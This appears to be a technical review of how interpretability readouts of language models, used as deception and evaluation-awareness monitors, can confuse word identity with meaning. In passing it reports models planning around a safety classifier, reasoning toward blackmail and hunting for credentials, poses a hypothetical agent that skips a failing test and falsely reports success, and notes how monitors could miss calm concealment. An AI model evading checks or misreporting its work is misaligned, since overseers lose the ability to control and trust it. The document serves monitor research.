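# Separating word identity from meaning in concept-direction readouts of language models

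## What a concept direction is and what its readout is meant to show

A concept direction is a vector inside a language model that researchers treat as representing a concept, such as deception, fear or awareness of being tested. The usual way to make one is to run two sets of texts through the model, one with the concept and one without it, average the model's internal activations over each set, and subtract one average from the other. To check whether a new transcript involves deception, researchers measure how far the model's activations on it point along the deception vector, and take a high value as a sign that it does. But texts about deception nearly always use different words from the texts in the other set, so the value may be high because of the words alone. Separating word identity from meaning involves testing whether this is the case.

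### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words produced by a tokenizer. "Bank" is probably a single token, while a rare surname may be split into four. For each token, the model looks up a fixed vector, called an embedding, that depends only on which token it is. "Bank" therefore has the same embedding in a sentence about a river as in one about a mortgage.

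Context comes in through the layers. At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the sum out (leaving aside some rescaling steps):

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k \right)$$

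Here $h_0$ is the embedding and $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. In each layer, attention ($\text{Attn}_k$) moves information between positions, so an earlier "river" can affect the representation of "bank". The MLP ($\text{MLP}_k$) transforms the information at each position separately. Below, "activation" means the residual stream at one layer and one token position, typically a list of several thousand numbers.

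Researchers look for a direction in that list rather than a single number because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, and no operation in the residual stream gives its separate axes a special role. A concept can therefore lie along any line through the space. The linear representation hypothesis is that concepts do lie along lines. In the strong version, every concept has its own direction, and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of these directions. In the weak version, only some concepts have their own direction. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version and substantial counterexamples to the strong one. They also caution that in the best-known case, refusal, a direction that changes how often a model refuses need not be the only way the model represents refusal.

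### Difference in means, and how to read a direction

The two sets of texts behind a direction are its contrast texts. Fix a layer and a token position, write $h$ for the activation there, and the direction is

$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{concept}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{no concept})$$

This is the difference in means. Some researchers also divide $v$ by its norm. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) does this, and notes that the subtraction approximately isolates the concept when the other components of the activations have similar averages in both sets. The condition matters because any difference in average tone, length, topic or vocabulary between the sets also goes into $v$.

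The formula doesn't specify which texts to compare or which token's activation to use. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), the activations come from the last token before the model's answer, and the model's own predictions determine which texts count as "valid". An invalid argument that the model labels valid is therefore grouped with the valid ones, which is right if the aim is to capture what the model treats as valid. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) instructs an AI agent to write 25 pairs of sentences that differ only in one concept-bearing token and to take the activation at that token. These pairs hold topic and length steady, but they also make the word the only difference between the two sentences.

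A readout is the number obtained by comparing a new activation with $v$. Two common readouts are the dot product and the cosine. Suppose activations had only two entries, and the concept texts averaged (3, 1) and the other texts (1, 1). Then $v$ = (2, 0). A new activation of (4, 3) has a dot product with $v$ of 4 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 8. The cosine divides that by the lengths of the two vectors, 5 and 2, which gives 0.8. Doubling the activation to (8, 6) doubles the dot product to 16 but leaves the cosine at 0.8. The dot product (or projection, when $v$ has length one) therefore depends on both the activation's size and its alignment with $v$, while the cosine depends only on alignment.

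Neither number has a natural zero, so a deception readout of 5 can't be interpreted without knowing what ordinary texts score. In the toy case, the average concept text scores 6 and the average text without the concept scores 2. The dividing line is therefore near 4, which can't be found without the contrast texts. The agent in *Retrieval is Enough* assumes that the sign of the dot product gives the side of the concept and the magnitude gives its strength. That rule fails in the toy case because both averages are positive.

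Researchers also use the cosine between two concept directions to test whether the model represents the concepts as related. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) showed that one can stretch and skew the space from which a model computes its next-word probabilities, and adjust the word vectors to match, so that the angles change but every probability stays the same. Training therefore gives no reason to prefer the ordinary cosine over a cosine in some skewed version of the space. Park and colleagues propose an alternative measure under which concepts that can vary independently, such as language and gender, are at right angles.

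### Trained probes and AUROC

The main alternative to the difference in means is the linear probe, a classifier (usually a logistic regression) that learns a weight for each entry of the activation, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum best predicts the label. Its weights also form a direction. The difference in means only subtracts two averages, whereas a probe is trained to separate the labelled examples and will use any feature that helps. Park and colleagues give the example of a corpus in which French texts are disproportionately about men, where a probe for French could also learn something about men. A difference in means on the same corpus would have the same fault. Their method guards against it by using pairs like "king" and "queen" that differ only in the target concept.

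Probes also tend to be less repeatable. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) tests repeatability by splitting the topics of the contrast texts into halves, building a direction from each half and measuring the cosine between the two directions. For English texts read at the last token in the E4B model, the cosine was 0.877 for differences in means and 0.676 for probe weights. For Yoruba texts in the E2B model, the figures were 0.105 and −0.016, so neither method produced a repeatable direction. High agreement is desirable, but it doesn't show whether a direction reflects meaning or particular words, because a word such as "lie" that occurs throughout the deception texts will occur in both halves.

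Researchers mostly score either kind of direction by its AUROC (also called AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher readout than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three deceptive texts score 9, 7 and 4, and three honest ones score 6, 3 and 2. The deceptive text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 4 against 6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Computing the AUROC doesn't require a threshold, though a monitor in actual use needs one.

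An AUROC of 1.0 means that a straight cut separates the two conditions perfectly, but it doesn't establish which distinction the model's internal state encodes. If every deceptive text in the test contains "lie" and no honest one does, a detector of that one word also scores 1.0. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) correctly infers the straight cut from its score, but over-reads the score in also concluding that the internal state already encodes the distinction without ambiguity.

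### The same word with another meaning, and another word with the same meaning

Word identity, or lexical identity, is which word form or token is present, regardless of its meaning in context. Semantic content is what the text conveys, and it stays the same under paraphrase and translation. Barez and colleagues similarly note that the surrounding sentence determines whether "bank" refers to a financial institution or the edge of a river, but that the concept of a financial institution should stay recognisably the same wherever it appears.

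The sentences "She borrowed from the bank" and "She rowed to the bank" share the word "bank" but use it in different senses, while "She borrowed from the lender" means nearly the same as the first sentence without using that word. If a direction for finance responds to word identity, the rowing sentence scores high and the lender sentence low. If it responds to meaning, the scores are reversed. The first sentence alone can't show which kind of direction it is, because it has both the expected word and the expected meaning, as most ordinary contrast texts do.

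*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* describes a second kind of direction, which is derived from words by design and needs no contrast texts. Each token has a vector in the model's output weights that makes the model more likely to write that token, and the method contrasts the vectors for one set of tokens with those for another. One of the resulting directions promotes refusal words, so the paper identifies it with the refusal direction that earlier work derived from activations. The two may coincide, but calling a vector the "refusal direction" does not establish whether it tracks the decision to refuse or the words models use to refuse.

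### Three claims behind one high number

An auditor who gets a high deception readout on a transcript might use it to support any of these:

1. The word claim: certain words are present, such as "lie" or "conceal".
2. The topic claim: the text is about deception, in whatever words.
3. The use claim: the model is itself representing or using the concept in what it does next.

The use claim is the one that matters for safety, and it needs the most evidence. Suppose an AI coding agent opens a file containing the comment "these timestamps lie, use the server clock", fixes the bug, and describes the fix accurately. A deception direction fires on the transcript, peaking on "lie". The word claim is true, but the transcript is about clocks, and the agent deceived nobody. Two other transcripts could produce the same readout for different reasons.

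| Transcript | Telltale words present | Text about deception | Agent deceiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads "these timestamps lie", fixes the bug and reports it accurately | yes | no | no |
| The agent faithfully summarises emails in which a supplier hides a fault, none of them containing "lie" or a similar word | no | yes | no |
| The agent skips a failing test and reports that all tests passed | no | no | yes |

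A direction that responds only to words would activate on the first transcript and miss the last, which is the one the auditor was looking for. A direction that responds to topic would lead the auditor to attribute the supplier's conduct to the agent. Real readouts often respond to topic. In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a vector for "desperate" activated while the company's model Claude, playing an email assistant, read another character's desperate emails, and spiked later as Claude reasoned towards blackmail.

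Support for the use claim has to come partly from intervention. Park and colleagues treat measuring a concept and changing it as separate senses of "linear representation" that coincide only under conditions they specify, and the title of *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* describes a case where measuring succeeds but changing fails. The standard intervention is steering, which means adding the direction to the activations and observing how the output changes. Even a clear effect can be hard to interpret. Anthropic amplified a feature for "unsafe and risky code" in an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview, during an episode in which the model had been searching for credentials. The feature clearly affected behaviour, but amplifying it reduced the unsafe searching and often led the model to refuse outright.

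### Readouts in the assessment of released models

These distinctions matter in practice because developers now rely on such readouts when they judge a model for release. For the April 2026 system card of Mythos Preview (the safety report that accompanies the model), Anthropic monitored training transcripts with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations using a few features from a large learned dictionary. An automated pipeline flagged a transcript when the peak activation of a feature for a concept such as deception or evaluation awareness fell in the top percentile of a calibration set. It then discarded clusters of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. This step removes cases where only the topic claim holds, which the size of the activation alone could not identify.

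For the same card, Anthropic examined an episode in which a safety classifier had blocked the model from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script, and the model planned a way around the block. Features for evasion and secrecy fired although the text at that point mentioned neither, which is strong evidence that they were not just responding to words. But a second tool, which turns activations into sentences, suggested that the model represented its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

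Later system cards make the strongest kind of claim. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated June, cites interpretability analyses as evidence that Mythos 5 is aware its reckless or destructive actions are transgressive while it performs them. By September the method had changed. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, an AI investigator reads transcripts alongside plain-language descriptions that a trained decoder produces from the activations. A description such as "a reward-model scoring example" is easier to read than a dot product, but the auditor still has to ask whether it reflects the wording, the topic or something the model is acting on.

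Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, applies that question to the Mythos Preview card. Emotion vectors might track functional emotions that drive the model's behaviour, or they might track the model's situation, such as being an agent that is running out of options, which people happen to describe in emotional language. Both accounts fit most of the published results. If the second is right, a monitor built on emotion vectors could miss calm, strategic concealment. Peiris points out that the card reports no emotion readings for its concealment episodes.

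Anthropic's scoring has since moved towards the use claim. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the ten-point scale from the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card. Scores of 2 to 5 cover weak evidence, or a state that is present but unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more requires a link to a concrete choice or action. For evaluation awareness, 43% of the audit transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema finds no estimate of how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

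## How word identity enters a difference of means

An auditor can't judge a high readout without knowing what contributed to the direction behind it. For a difference of means, the auditor can work this out algebraically, because averaging and subtracting are linear and the residual stream is a sum. The calculation starts with the embeddings, which depend only on word identity.

### At the embedding layer the direction is a word count

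Take a text of 100 tokens, two of which are "sorry". The average of its embeddings is 0.02 times the embedding of "sorry", plus a similar term for every other word in the text ("word" being shorthand for token here). Averaging over a set of texts averages these frequencies. Write $p_w$ for the average frequency of word $w$ in the concept texts, $q_w$ for its average frequency in the other texts, and $e_w$ for its embedding. The difference in means at the embedding layer is then

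$$v_0 = \sum_w (p_w - q_w)\, e_w$$

The formula is exact for models with rotary position encoding, which add no position vector at this stage, as *Curved Inference* (2025) notes. GPT-2 and similar models do add one, and *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) formalises this set-up. In those models, $v_0$ also includes a term for any difference in text length.

Each token has a fixed score, $e_w \cdot v_0$, and the readout of a text is the average of its tokens' scores, so word order has no effect. "The agent deceived the user" and "The user deceived the agent" contain the same tokens, so they have the same average embedding and get the same readout. The readout is therefore a word-counting classifier whose scores come from a language model's internals.

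Common words such as "the" also affect $v_0$. Suppose "sorry" makes up 1% of the tokens in apologies and 0% elsewhere, while "the" makes up 5% and 6%. Both differences are one percentage point, so "the" gets the same weight in $v_0$ as "sorry", with the opposite sign. "The" may contribute more than "sorry", because common tokens can have longer embeddings than rare ones. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) reports this for a Llama-style model with a billion parameters.

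The embeddings contain some meaning. *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that most pairs of token embeddings are close to orthogonal, but the exceptions include related words as well as variants in capitalisation and word ending. A $v_0$ built on "sorry" may therefore give "apologies" a positive score, even if "apologies" appeared in none of the contrast texts. But the score would be the same in every context, including a sentence about how to spell the word.

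### What the later layers add

By layer $L$ the attention and MLP blocks have added their writes to the embedding. Since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, the direction splits into the same parts:

$$v_L = v_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left( \Delta\text{Attn}_k + \Delta\text{MLP}_k \right)$$

Each $\Delta$ is the average write on the concept texts minus the average write on the others. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate roughly two million stories for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as admitting error and hiding error. They took the difference in means for each pair as its direction. As a check, they added up the recorded writes and reproduced the directions to within 1%.

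Separating $v_0$ from the rest of the direction does not separate word identity from meaning, because the blocks also read the words. Scherbakov and colleagues leave the first three blocks of Qwen3-8B out of one plot because the MLP writes there consist mostly of copied information about the input token. The formula counts that copied information as a write, not as part of $v_0$.

Word identity can affect a readout at the last token even when every contrast text ends with the same token, such as the colon after "Answer". In that case, $v_0$ at that position is exactly zero and all of $v_L$ comes from the blocks, but what the blocks write still depends on the earlier words.

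Some recent models need additional terms. The smaller Gemma 4 models have a separate lookup vector for the current token in each layer. The model gates this vector, projects it and adds it to the residual stream (Raschka, *per layer embeddings*). *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a model with a lookup table for short sequences of tokens at layer 2, and with four parallel residual branches instead of one stream. An auditor of the Qwen model has to specify which branch or combination of branches a direction comes from. In both designs, word identity enters again above the embedding layer, so removing $v_0$ would not remove it.

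### Three routes from a word to a readout

Word identity enters most directly through the current word's embedding, which stays in the residual stream unless some block cancels it. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to recover the input token from the residual stream. The probes were most accurate in the earliest layers. Accuracy dipped in the middle layers and then partly recovered, so the model did not simply replace word identity with meaning in later layers.

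Jaiswal and colleagues found contrary evidence. When they swapped one token for a similar one in template sentences, such as "ibuprofen" for "acetaminophen", the hidden states stayed nearly the same until the last few layers. However, they chose pairs that fit the same contexts, unlike "sorry" and most words in a text without an apology. They also report raw distances, and activations usually grow with depth, so small distances in early layers are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem.

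Information about a word can also reach later positions through attention. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied attention heads that copy earlier text in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They transplanted each head's output from a prompt with a repeated passage into a prompt without one. Some heads then raised the probability of the passage's next token, even when the passage consisted of random tokens. Others raised the probability of the second token of a multi-token word like "waxwing", which suggests that they carry the whole word.

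The two groups of heads turned out to do different jobs. In Llama-2-7B, disabling the heads that copy exact tokens broke the copying of nonsense but left translation intact, while disabling the whole-word heads hurt translation, synonyms and antonyms and spared verbatim copying. With 32 of the exact-copy heads disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence it had been told to repeat. (In Pythia-6.9B the effect of disabling the exact-copy heads was less clear.)

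Attention carries both the form and the meaning of earlier words. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) uses the weights of the two kinds of attention head to separate what a word means from how it is written within a single hidden state. A direction averaged over such states can include either, even when the states are read at a full stop or at the end of the text.

The last way word identity can enter is through the model's predictions. A language model has to predict the next token, so its late layers increasingly represent words that haven't appeared yet. After "I am so", a late layer may represent "sorry" as a likely next word, and a direction that partly encodes "sorry" would respond even if the next word turned out to be "tired".

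Scherbakov and colleagues measured something close to all three routes in Qwen3-8B. They gave each word a polarity, based on which pole of a concept it is typical of, and correlated polarity with the readout across 3.3 million story tokens. The correlation with the current word fell from 0.36 near the first block to 0.075 at the output. For preceding words it reached 0.44 at block 22 of 36, and for later words it rose from about zero to 0.21 at block 32. In the middle of the network, the readout at a token therefore correlates more strongly with the words before it than with the token itself. Word identity does not explain all of this correlation. A direction that tracked only meaning would also correlate with polarity to some extent, because people who are apologising tend to use words for apologising.

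### The "sorry" example

Let $m$ be a unit vector for apologising and $s$ a unit vector for the word "sorry", at right angles to each other. Suppose every apology in the contrast texts adds $0.6m + 0.8s$ to the activation, the other texts add neither, and everything else averages out. The difference in means is

$$v = 0.6m + 0.8s$$

This has length one, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Now compare the training texts with two new ones.

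| Text | Activation | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| Training apology, with "sorry" | $0.6m + 0.8s$ | 1.0 |
| Training text without an apology | 0 | 0 |
| "That was my fault and I'll put it right" | $m$ | 0.6 |
| A spelling guide that quotes "sorry" | $s$ | 0.8 |

The direction $v$ separates its own training texts perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, but it ranks the spelling guide above the real apology. A threshold of 0.5, halfway between the two training averages, flags both. If each component has only the strength it had in training, the apology scores 0.36 and the spelling guide 0.64, so the threshold misses the apology and flags the guide. More contrast texts of the same kind won't help, because the difference between their averages converges on the same $v$.

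Steering doesn't separate word identity from meaning either, because adding $v$ to the activations pushes the model towards both apologising and writing "sorry". When Scherbakov and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B on 20 concept pairs, the words most typical of the target concept rose from 1.87% of the output to 3.99% at the highest strength. We would expect either component to produce this increase.

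In the real stories, "sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 English stories about admitting error and in none of the 200 about hiding it. The vocabulary differs even though the two stories in each pair share a setup and characters, which was meant to hold everything except the concept constant. The toy example exaggerates this difference, since about four fifths of the real stories about admitting error don't contain "sorry".

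A word confound can arise even when no single word appears everywhere. Scherbakov and colleagues also took a difference in means of weighted word counts, without a language model, and used it to classify held-out English stories. This classifier's median AUROC over the 1,036 pairs was 0.986. It did worse on some of the distinctions that matter most for safety, such as truthfulness against lying, where its AUROC was 0.834.

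One test of how much of a real direction is $s$ replaced the 30 most distinctive words of each pole with neutral nouns such as "thing" and "place", then extracted the direction again. For eight of ten concepts, the new direction had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the old one. If the removed part was orthogonal to the part that remained, those 60 words accounted for roughly 4 to 12% of the original direction's squared length. For "utilitarian push", the cosine was 0.78, which gives 39% under the same assumption. Masking 60 other words left every cosine at 0.98 or above.

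Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that the directions mostly capture the concept and not just its characteristic vocabulary. Their masking result supports only a weaker claim, that a few dozen words don't dominate most of these directions. Thousands of smaller differences in word frequency survive the masking and also enter the average. The tests on held-out languages are better evidence. Directions built without one of the five story languages still classified the stories in that language almost perfectly, with a median AUROC between 0.997 and 0.999. A direction made only of particular English word forms could not do that for Mandarin. The directions evidently have a substantial $m$, but how much $s$ they also contain is an open question.

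They also found that directions from separate samples of stories agreed more closely when the two poles used more different words. The similarity of the poles' word frequencies alone predicted this agreement, with a rank correlation of about 0.6 in all three models. Truthfulness versus lying was among the slowest 5% of pairs to reach a stable direction. Subtle concepts may give less repeatable directions whatever words the stories use. Still, an auditor who keeps only the most repeatable directions will tend to select those whose poles differ most in their words.

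### Shared words against shared meanings

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, directly compared the effects of word and meaning to study neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation for these neurons is that models have more concepts than neurons, so some neurons have to represent several concepts. But a neuron that responds to both "bank" the lender and "bank" the riverside may be responding only to the word they share.

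They took 407 nouns and verbs, each with at least two clearly different senses, from a corpus in which people had labelled the sense of each word. They then paired sentences in a two-by-two design, illustrated here with "plant".

| | Same sense | Different sense |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "plant" (factory) and "plant" (factory) | "plant" (factory) and "plant" (greenery) |
| **Different word** | "plant" (factory) and "factory" | "plant" (factory) and an unrelated word |

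For each pair of sentences, they recorded the MLP neuron activations at the target word and computed the cosine between them. Activations were consistently more similar for the same word in different senses than for different words in the same sense, in all nine models they tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. The synonym comparison covers only 251 of the words, because the others had no synonym that appeared often enough in the corpus.

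Their summary statistic is the lexical contribution ratio. With $S$ for the average similarity in each condition,

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{S_{\text{same word, different sense}} - S_{\text{different word, same sense}}}{S_{\text{both same}} - S_{\text{both different}}}$$

If a shared word adds $W$ to the similarity, a shared meaning adds $M$, and the two effects sum, this measure equals $(W - M)/(W + M)$. It is 1 when only the word matters, 0 when the two matter equally, and −1 when only meaning matters. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 at the first layer to 0.29 at the last. These values mean that a shared word added between six and seven times as much similarity as a shared meaning at the first layer, and 1.8 times as much at the last.

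The exact values depend on the words. On Wikipedia sentences for 20 nouns, GPT-2's ratio ran from 0.98 to 0.57. The assumption that the effects add is also less accurate in some models than in others. Ait Hou and Hwa report an interaction between word and meaning below 0.04 in every model, but the whole range in the denominator is only about 0.09 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The ordering of the conditions doesn't rely on that assumption, so it is more reliable than the exact values.

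They found a similar pattern in sparse autoencoders, whose features are each supposed to correspond to a single concept. Of the features active on a given ambiguous word, 18 to 36% blend the word's senses. In GPT-2's first layer, for example, an average of 33.6 features were active per word, and 10.4 of them responded about equally to both senses. A dictionary of features four times as large gave nearly the same proportions.

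But a feature that ignores the sense of a word doesn't necessarily encode the word. The main example in Ait Hou and Hwa is a GPT-2 feature that responds alike to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and fires on 47.5% of inputs. They describe it as encoding lexical form, but a feature that fires for 232 words can't identify any one of them. A feature that tracked something as general as part of speech or position in the sentence would also respond alike to both senses. The 18 to 36% is better read as an upper limit on the share of these features that track word forms.

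### Does the effect come from the embeddings?

The same word starts with the same embedding in every sentence, so some overlap is unavoidable. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the effect they measure goes beyond this overlap. Their test is whether $R_{\text{lex}}$ is higher in the MLP neurons than in the raw embeddings, where they report values of 0.71 to 0.88.

The paper's results meet this criterion only at the first layer, and only in six of the eight models checked. BERT and ELECTRA, which read text in both directions, fail it even there. GPT-2 passes narrowly, with 0.735 against a baseline of 0.713, but drops to 0.629 by the next layer and never rises above the baseline again. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters starts at 0.911 against a baseline of 0.815 and drops to 0.406 by layer 5.

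It doesn't follow that the effect *is* inherited, because the criterion isn't a good test in either direction. In the raw embeddings a word has the same vector whatever its sense. Leaving inflections aside, both same-word conditions therefore have a similarity of 1, and the ratio reduces to

$$R_{\text{lex}}^{\text{emb}} = \frac{1 - S_{\text{different word, same sense}}}{1 - S_{\text{both different}}}$$

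The baseline is below 1 only because synonyms have more similar embeddings than unrelated words do, so it measures that similarity. A representation with no access to context can score 0.71, so a score of 0.735 one step later is little evidence that the model has amplified word identity.

In higher layers, the ratio can fall while the word's contribution stays the same. If $W$ remains at 4 while $M$ grows from 1 to 2, the ratio drops from 0.6 to 0.33. Finding out how much of the overlap is inherited from the embedding requires changing or removing the embedding's contribution and measuring how much the overlap shrinks.

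### From neurons to concept directions

Ait Hou and Hwa measured MLP neurons at the position of a single word. A concept direction is an average over many words and texts in the residual stream, so their figures don't apply to it. For example, a ratio of 0.29 does not mean that 29% of a deception direction comes from vocabulary.

Each MLP multiplies its neuron activations by a fixed matrix and adds the result to the residual stream, so word-form information in the neurons can end up in the $\Delta\text{MLP}$ terms, although the matrix may shrink it. Ait Hou and Hwa found the same ordering of the four conditions in the outputs of the attention heads, which supply the $\Delta\text{Attn}$ terms. Rizwan and colleagues found direct evidence in the residual stream, where sentences with shared words but different meanings could lie closer together than paraphrases. This error became less common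 in deeper layers but did not disappear. Ait Hou and Hwa attributed much of the word effect to about 20 dimensions, so removing it from a direction may be feasible.

The subtraction in a difference in means gives some protection against word identity that neuron overlap lacks. If "bank" occurs equally often in both sets of contrast texts, its embedding cancels out of $v_0$, however strongly the neurons respond to it. The part of the blocks' writes for "bank" that doesn't depend on context also cancels. The remaining part depends on how the word is used in each set, which is much closer to what the auditor wants. The size of the word confound therefore depends heavily on the contrast texts, which the auditor controls.

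## Building contrast texts that do not give the answer away by their words

Word identity is easiest to address while writing the contrast texts. The auditor writes matched pairs, measures how well a classifier that uses only word counts can separate the two sets, masks or rewrites the words that most distinguish them, and rebuilds the direction to see how far it has moved. The auditor then repeats the process with the concept framed in different words.

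### Writing matched pairs

For some concepts the two sets can have exactly the same vocabulary. Take two sentences about what happened and two about what someone said, and combine them in all four ways:

| | "She told the team that her change was to blame." | "She told the team that the server was to blame." |
|---|---|---|
| **"Dana's change broke the build."** | honest | deceptive |
| **"A server fault broke the build."** | deceptive | honest |

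Each sentence occurs once among the honest texts and once among the deceptive ones. If the sentences also have the same number of tokens, every difference $p_w - q_w$ is zero, and so is the embedding-layer direction $v_0$. A classifier that uses only word counts can do no better than chance. Any direction in later layers must come from combining the two sentences.

Even in this design, the wording can give the answer away, because the honest texts repeat a noun ("change" and "change", or "server" and "server") and the deceptive ones don't. Attention heads that copy earlier tokens could respond to that repetition. Rewording the statements to "she had caused it herself" and "the hardware was to blame" removes the repetition and keeps the design balanced.

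Few concepts allow such an exact balance. Rearranging neutral sentences cannot make a character frightened, for example, so the writer has to use different words on the two sides and then screen for the worst giveaways. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which builds steering vectors from lists of clue words, automates this screening. Its filters reject near-synonyms of the answer, generic placeholders such as "thing" or "place", and any pair of lists whose lengths differ by more than two tokens. A language model then checks the surviving pairs for leakage, balance and other properties. The last filter is more doubtful for an audit because it drops a pair if a probe on the model's activations separates the two lists with an AUROC below 0.70, which will tend to favour pairs with an obvious difference in vocabulary.

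### Two recipes for generated stories

Writing thousands of pairs by hand is impractical, so researchers increasingly have language models do it. For its emotion vectors, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt gave the model one of 171 emotion words and one of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence, and asked for paragraph-length stories about a character who feels that emotion. Twelve stories per topic make 1,200 per emotion, or about 205,000 altogether. Anthropic averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. It then averaged over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions. (It also projected out components estimated from neutral dialogues.)

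Under the prompt printed in the appendix, the writer can't use the emotion word or its direct synonyms and must convey the feeling through actions, body language, tone of voice and circumstances. The vector for "desperate" therefore shouldn't depend much on the word "desperate" in the stories. But it could still depend on the words used instead, which the ban doesn't cover. Anthropic prints five randomly chosen stories for each of twelve emotions, and "steady" occurs in three of the five calm ones. "Relaxed", itself one of the 171 emotion words, occurs in one. Characters wipe their palms on their jeans in two of the five nervous stories, and a character's jaw "went slack" in two of the surprised ones.

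The prompt asks for varied turns of phrase, but each request covers a single topic, so the same gesture can recur across topics. Anthropic says the vectors probably still contain some confounds from the dataset. It also reports that they respond most strongly to the parts of a story that express the emotion or let the reader infer it. This finding eases concern about plot and setting more than concern about the word "steady", which occurs in those same parts.

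Scherbakov and colleagues adapted the recipe to pairs of opposites. The only human input for each pair is a sentence or two of guidance, for example that one agent works towards the intended objective while another exploits the reward system for credit. A language model invents a set-up and writes two stories from it, one for each pole. Combining five languages, ten genres, ten set-ups and two story-writing models gives 1,000 stories per pole. The full corpus, Feature Stories, has 2,072,000 stories and cost about $500. The averages again leave out the first 50 tokens.

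Even with a shared set-up, the two plots need different words. Besides the 39 stories with "sorry", 76 of the 200 English stories about admitting error contain "admit", compared with 18 of those about hiding it. Another pair contrasts steganographic intent (hiding a message inside innocent-looking text) with benign obfuscation. The phrase "no hidden" occurs in 33 of the 200 benign stories and in none of the steganographic ones. The models that wrote the benign stories often stated outright that nothing was hidden, so the concept's own vocabulary appears in the stories being subtracted.

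For the median pair, no story contains the name of its pole. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the words don't give the pole away, because many of the names are phrases, and a story can avoid "admitting error" but still use "admit" in every paragraph.

### What to subtract

The two recipes also differ in what they subtract. Write $\mu_e$ for the average activation on stories about emotion $e$, and $S$ for the set of emotions in the comparison. Anthropic's vector, before the projection step, is

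$$v_e = \mu_e - \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{j \in S} \mu_j$$

Suppose activations had two entries, for pleasantness and agitation, with calm at (2, −2), sad at (−2, −2), and anxious and angry both at (−2, 2). The mean of these four is (−1, 0), and subtracting it from calm gives a calm vector of (3, −2), which mostly reflects pleasantness. If the set contained only calm and joy, with joy at (2, 2), the mean would be (2, 0), and the same calm stories would give a calm vector of (0, −2), which reflects only agitation.

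Scherbakov and colleagues argue that most of the 171 emotions in Anthropic's recipe are negative, so a vector for calm largely follows the general axis from negative to positive. They also argue that writing stories independently for each emotion introduces differences in topic and register. The objection about topic seems overstated because Anthropic used the same 100 topics for every emotion, though the characters and events vary within each topic.

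Changing the set of emotions $S$ adds the same vector to every $v_e$, so the difference between any two emotion vectors stays the same. For example, $v_{\text{calm}} - v_{\text{anxious}}$ equals $\mu_{\text{calm}} - \mu_{\text{anxious}}$ whatever else is in $S$. An auditor who has the raw vectors can therefore recover the contrast between an emotion and a named opposite. But the readout of a single vector, or the cosine between two of them, can't be interpreted without knowing which emotions are in $S$.

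The choice of which mean to subtract matters when researchers reuse a method. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), which simulates legal testimony, follows Anthropic's method in banning the emotion word and starting at token 50, but it subtracts a different mean, taken over 23 emotions. Even with the same model and stories, its vectors would be offset from Anthropic's by the difference between the two means.

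Using a named opposite as the contrast also has a drawback. On a direction from anxious to calm, a low readout is evidence of anxiety, and a text with no emotion falls somewhere in between. For monitoring, the best comparison texts are probably the ones the monitor will have to distinguish from real cases. For example, honest reports of failed tests are more useful for building a deception monitor for coding agents than honest personal letters are.

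### Measuring how far the words separate the texts

A text-only baseline, a classifier that never sees the model's activations, measures how well the text alone predicts the label. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) builds one for a probe that detects unsafe prompts. It turns each prompt into a list of word counts, giving more weight to words that occur in fewer prompts (TF-IDF). A logistic regression then learns one weight per word and predicts the label from the weighted sum. The paper repeats this with adjacent word pairs added, with sequences of three to five characters, and with length alone, and uses the best of the four as the baseline. It trains and tests these classifiers on the same data splits as the probe to keep the comparison fair.

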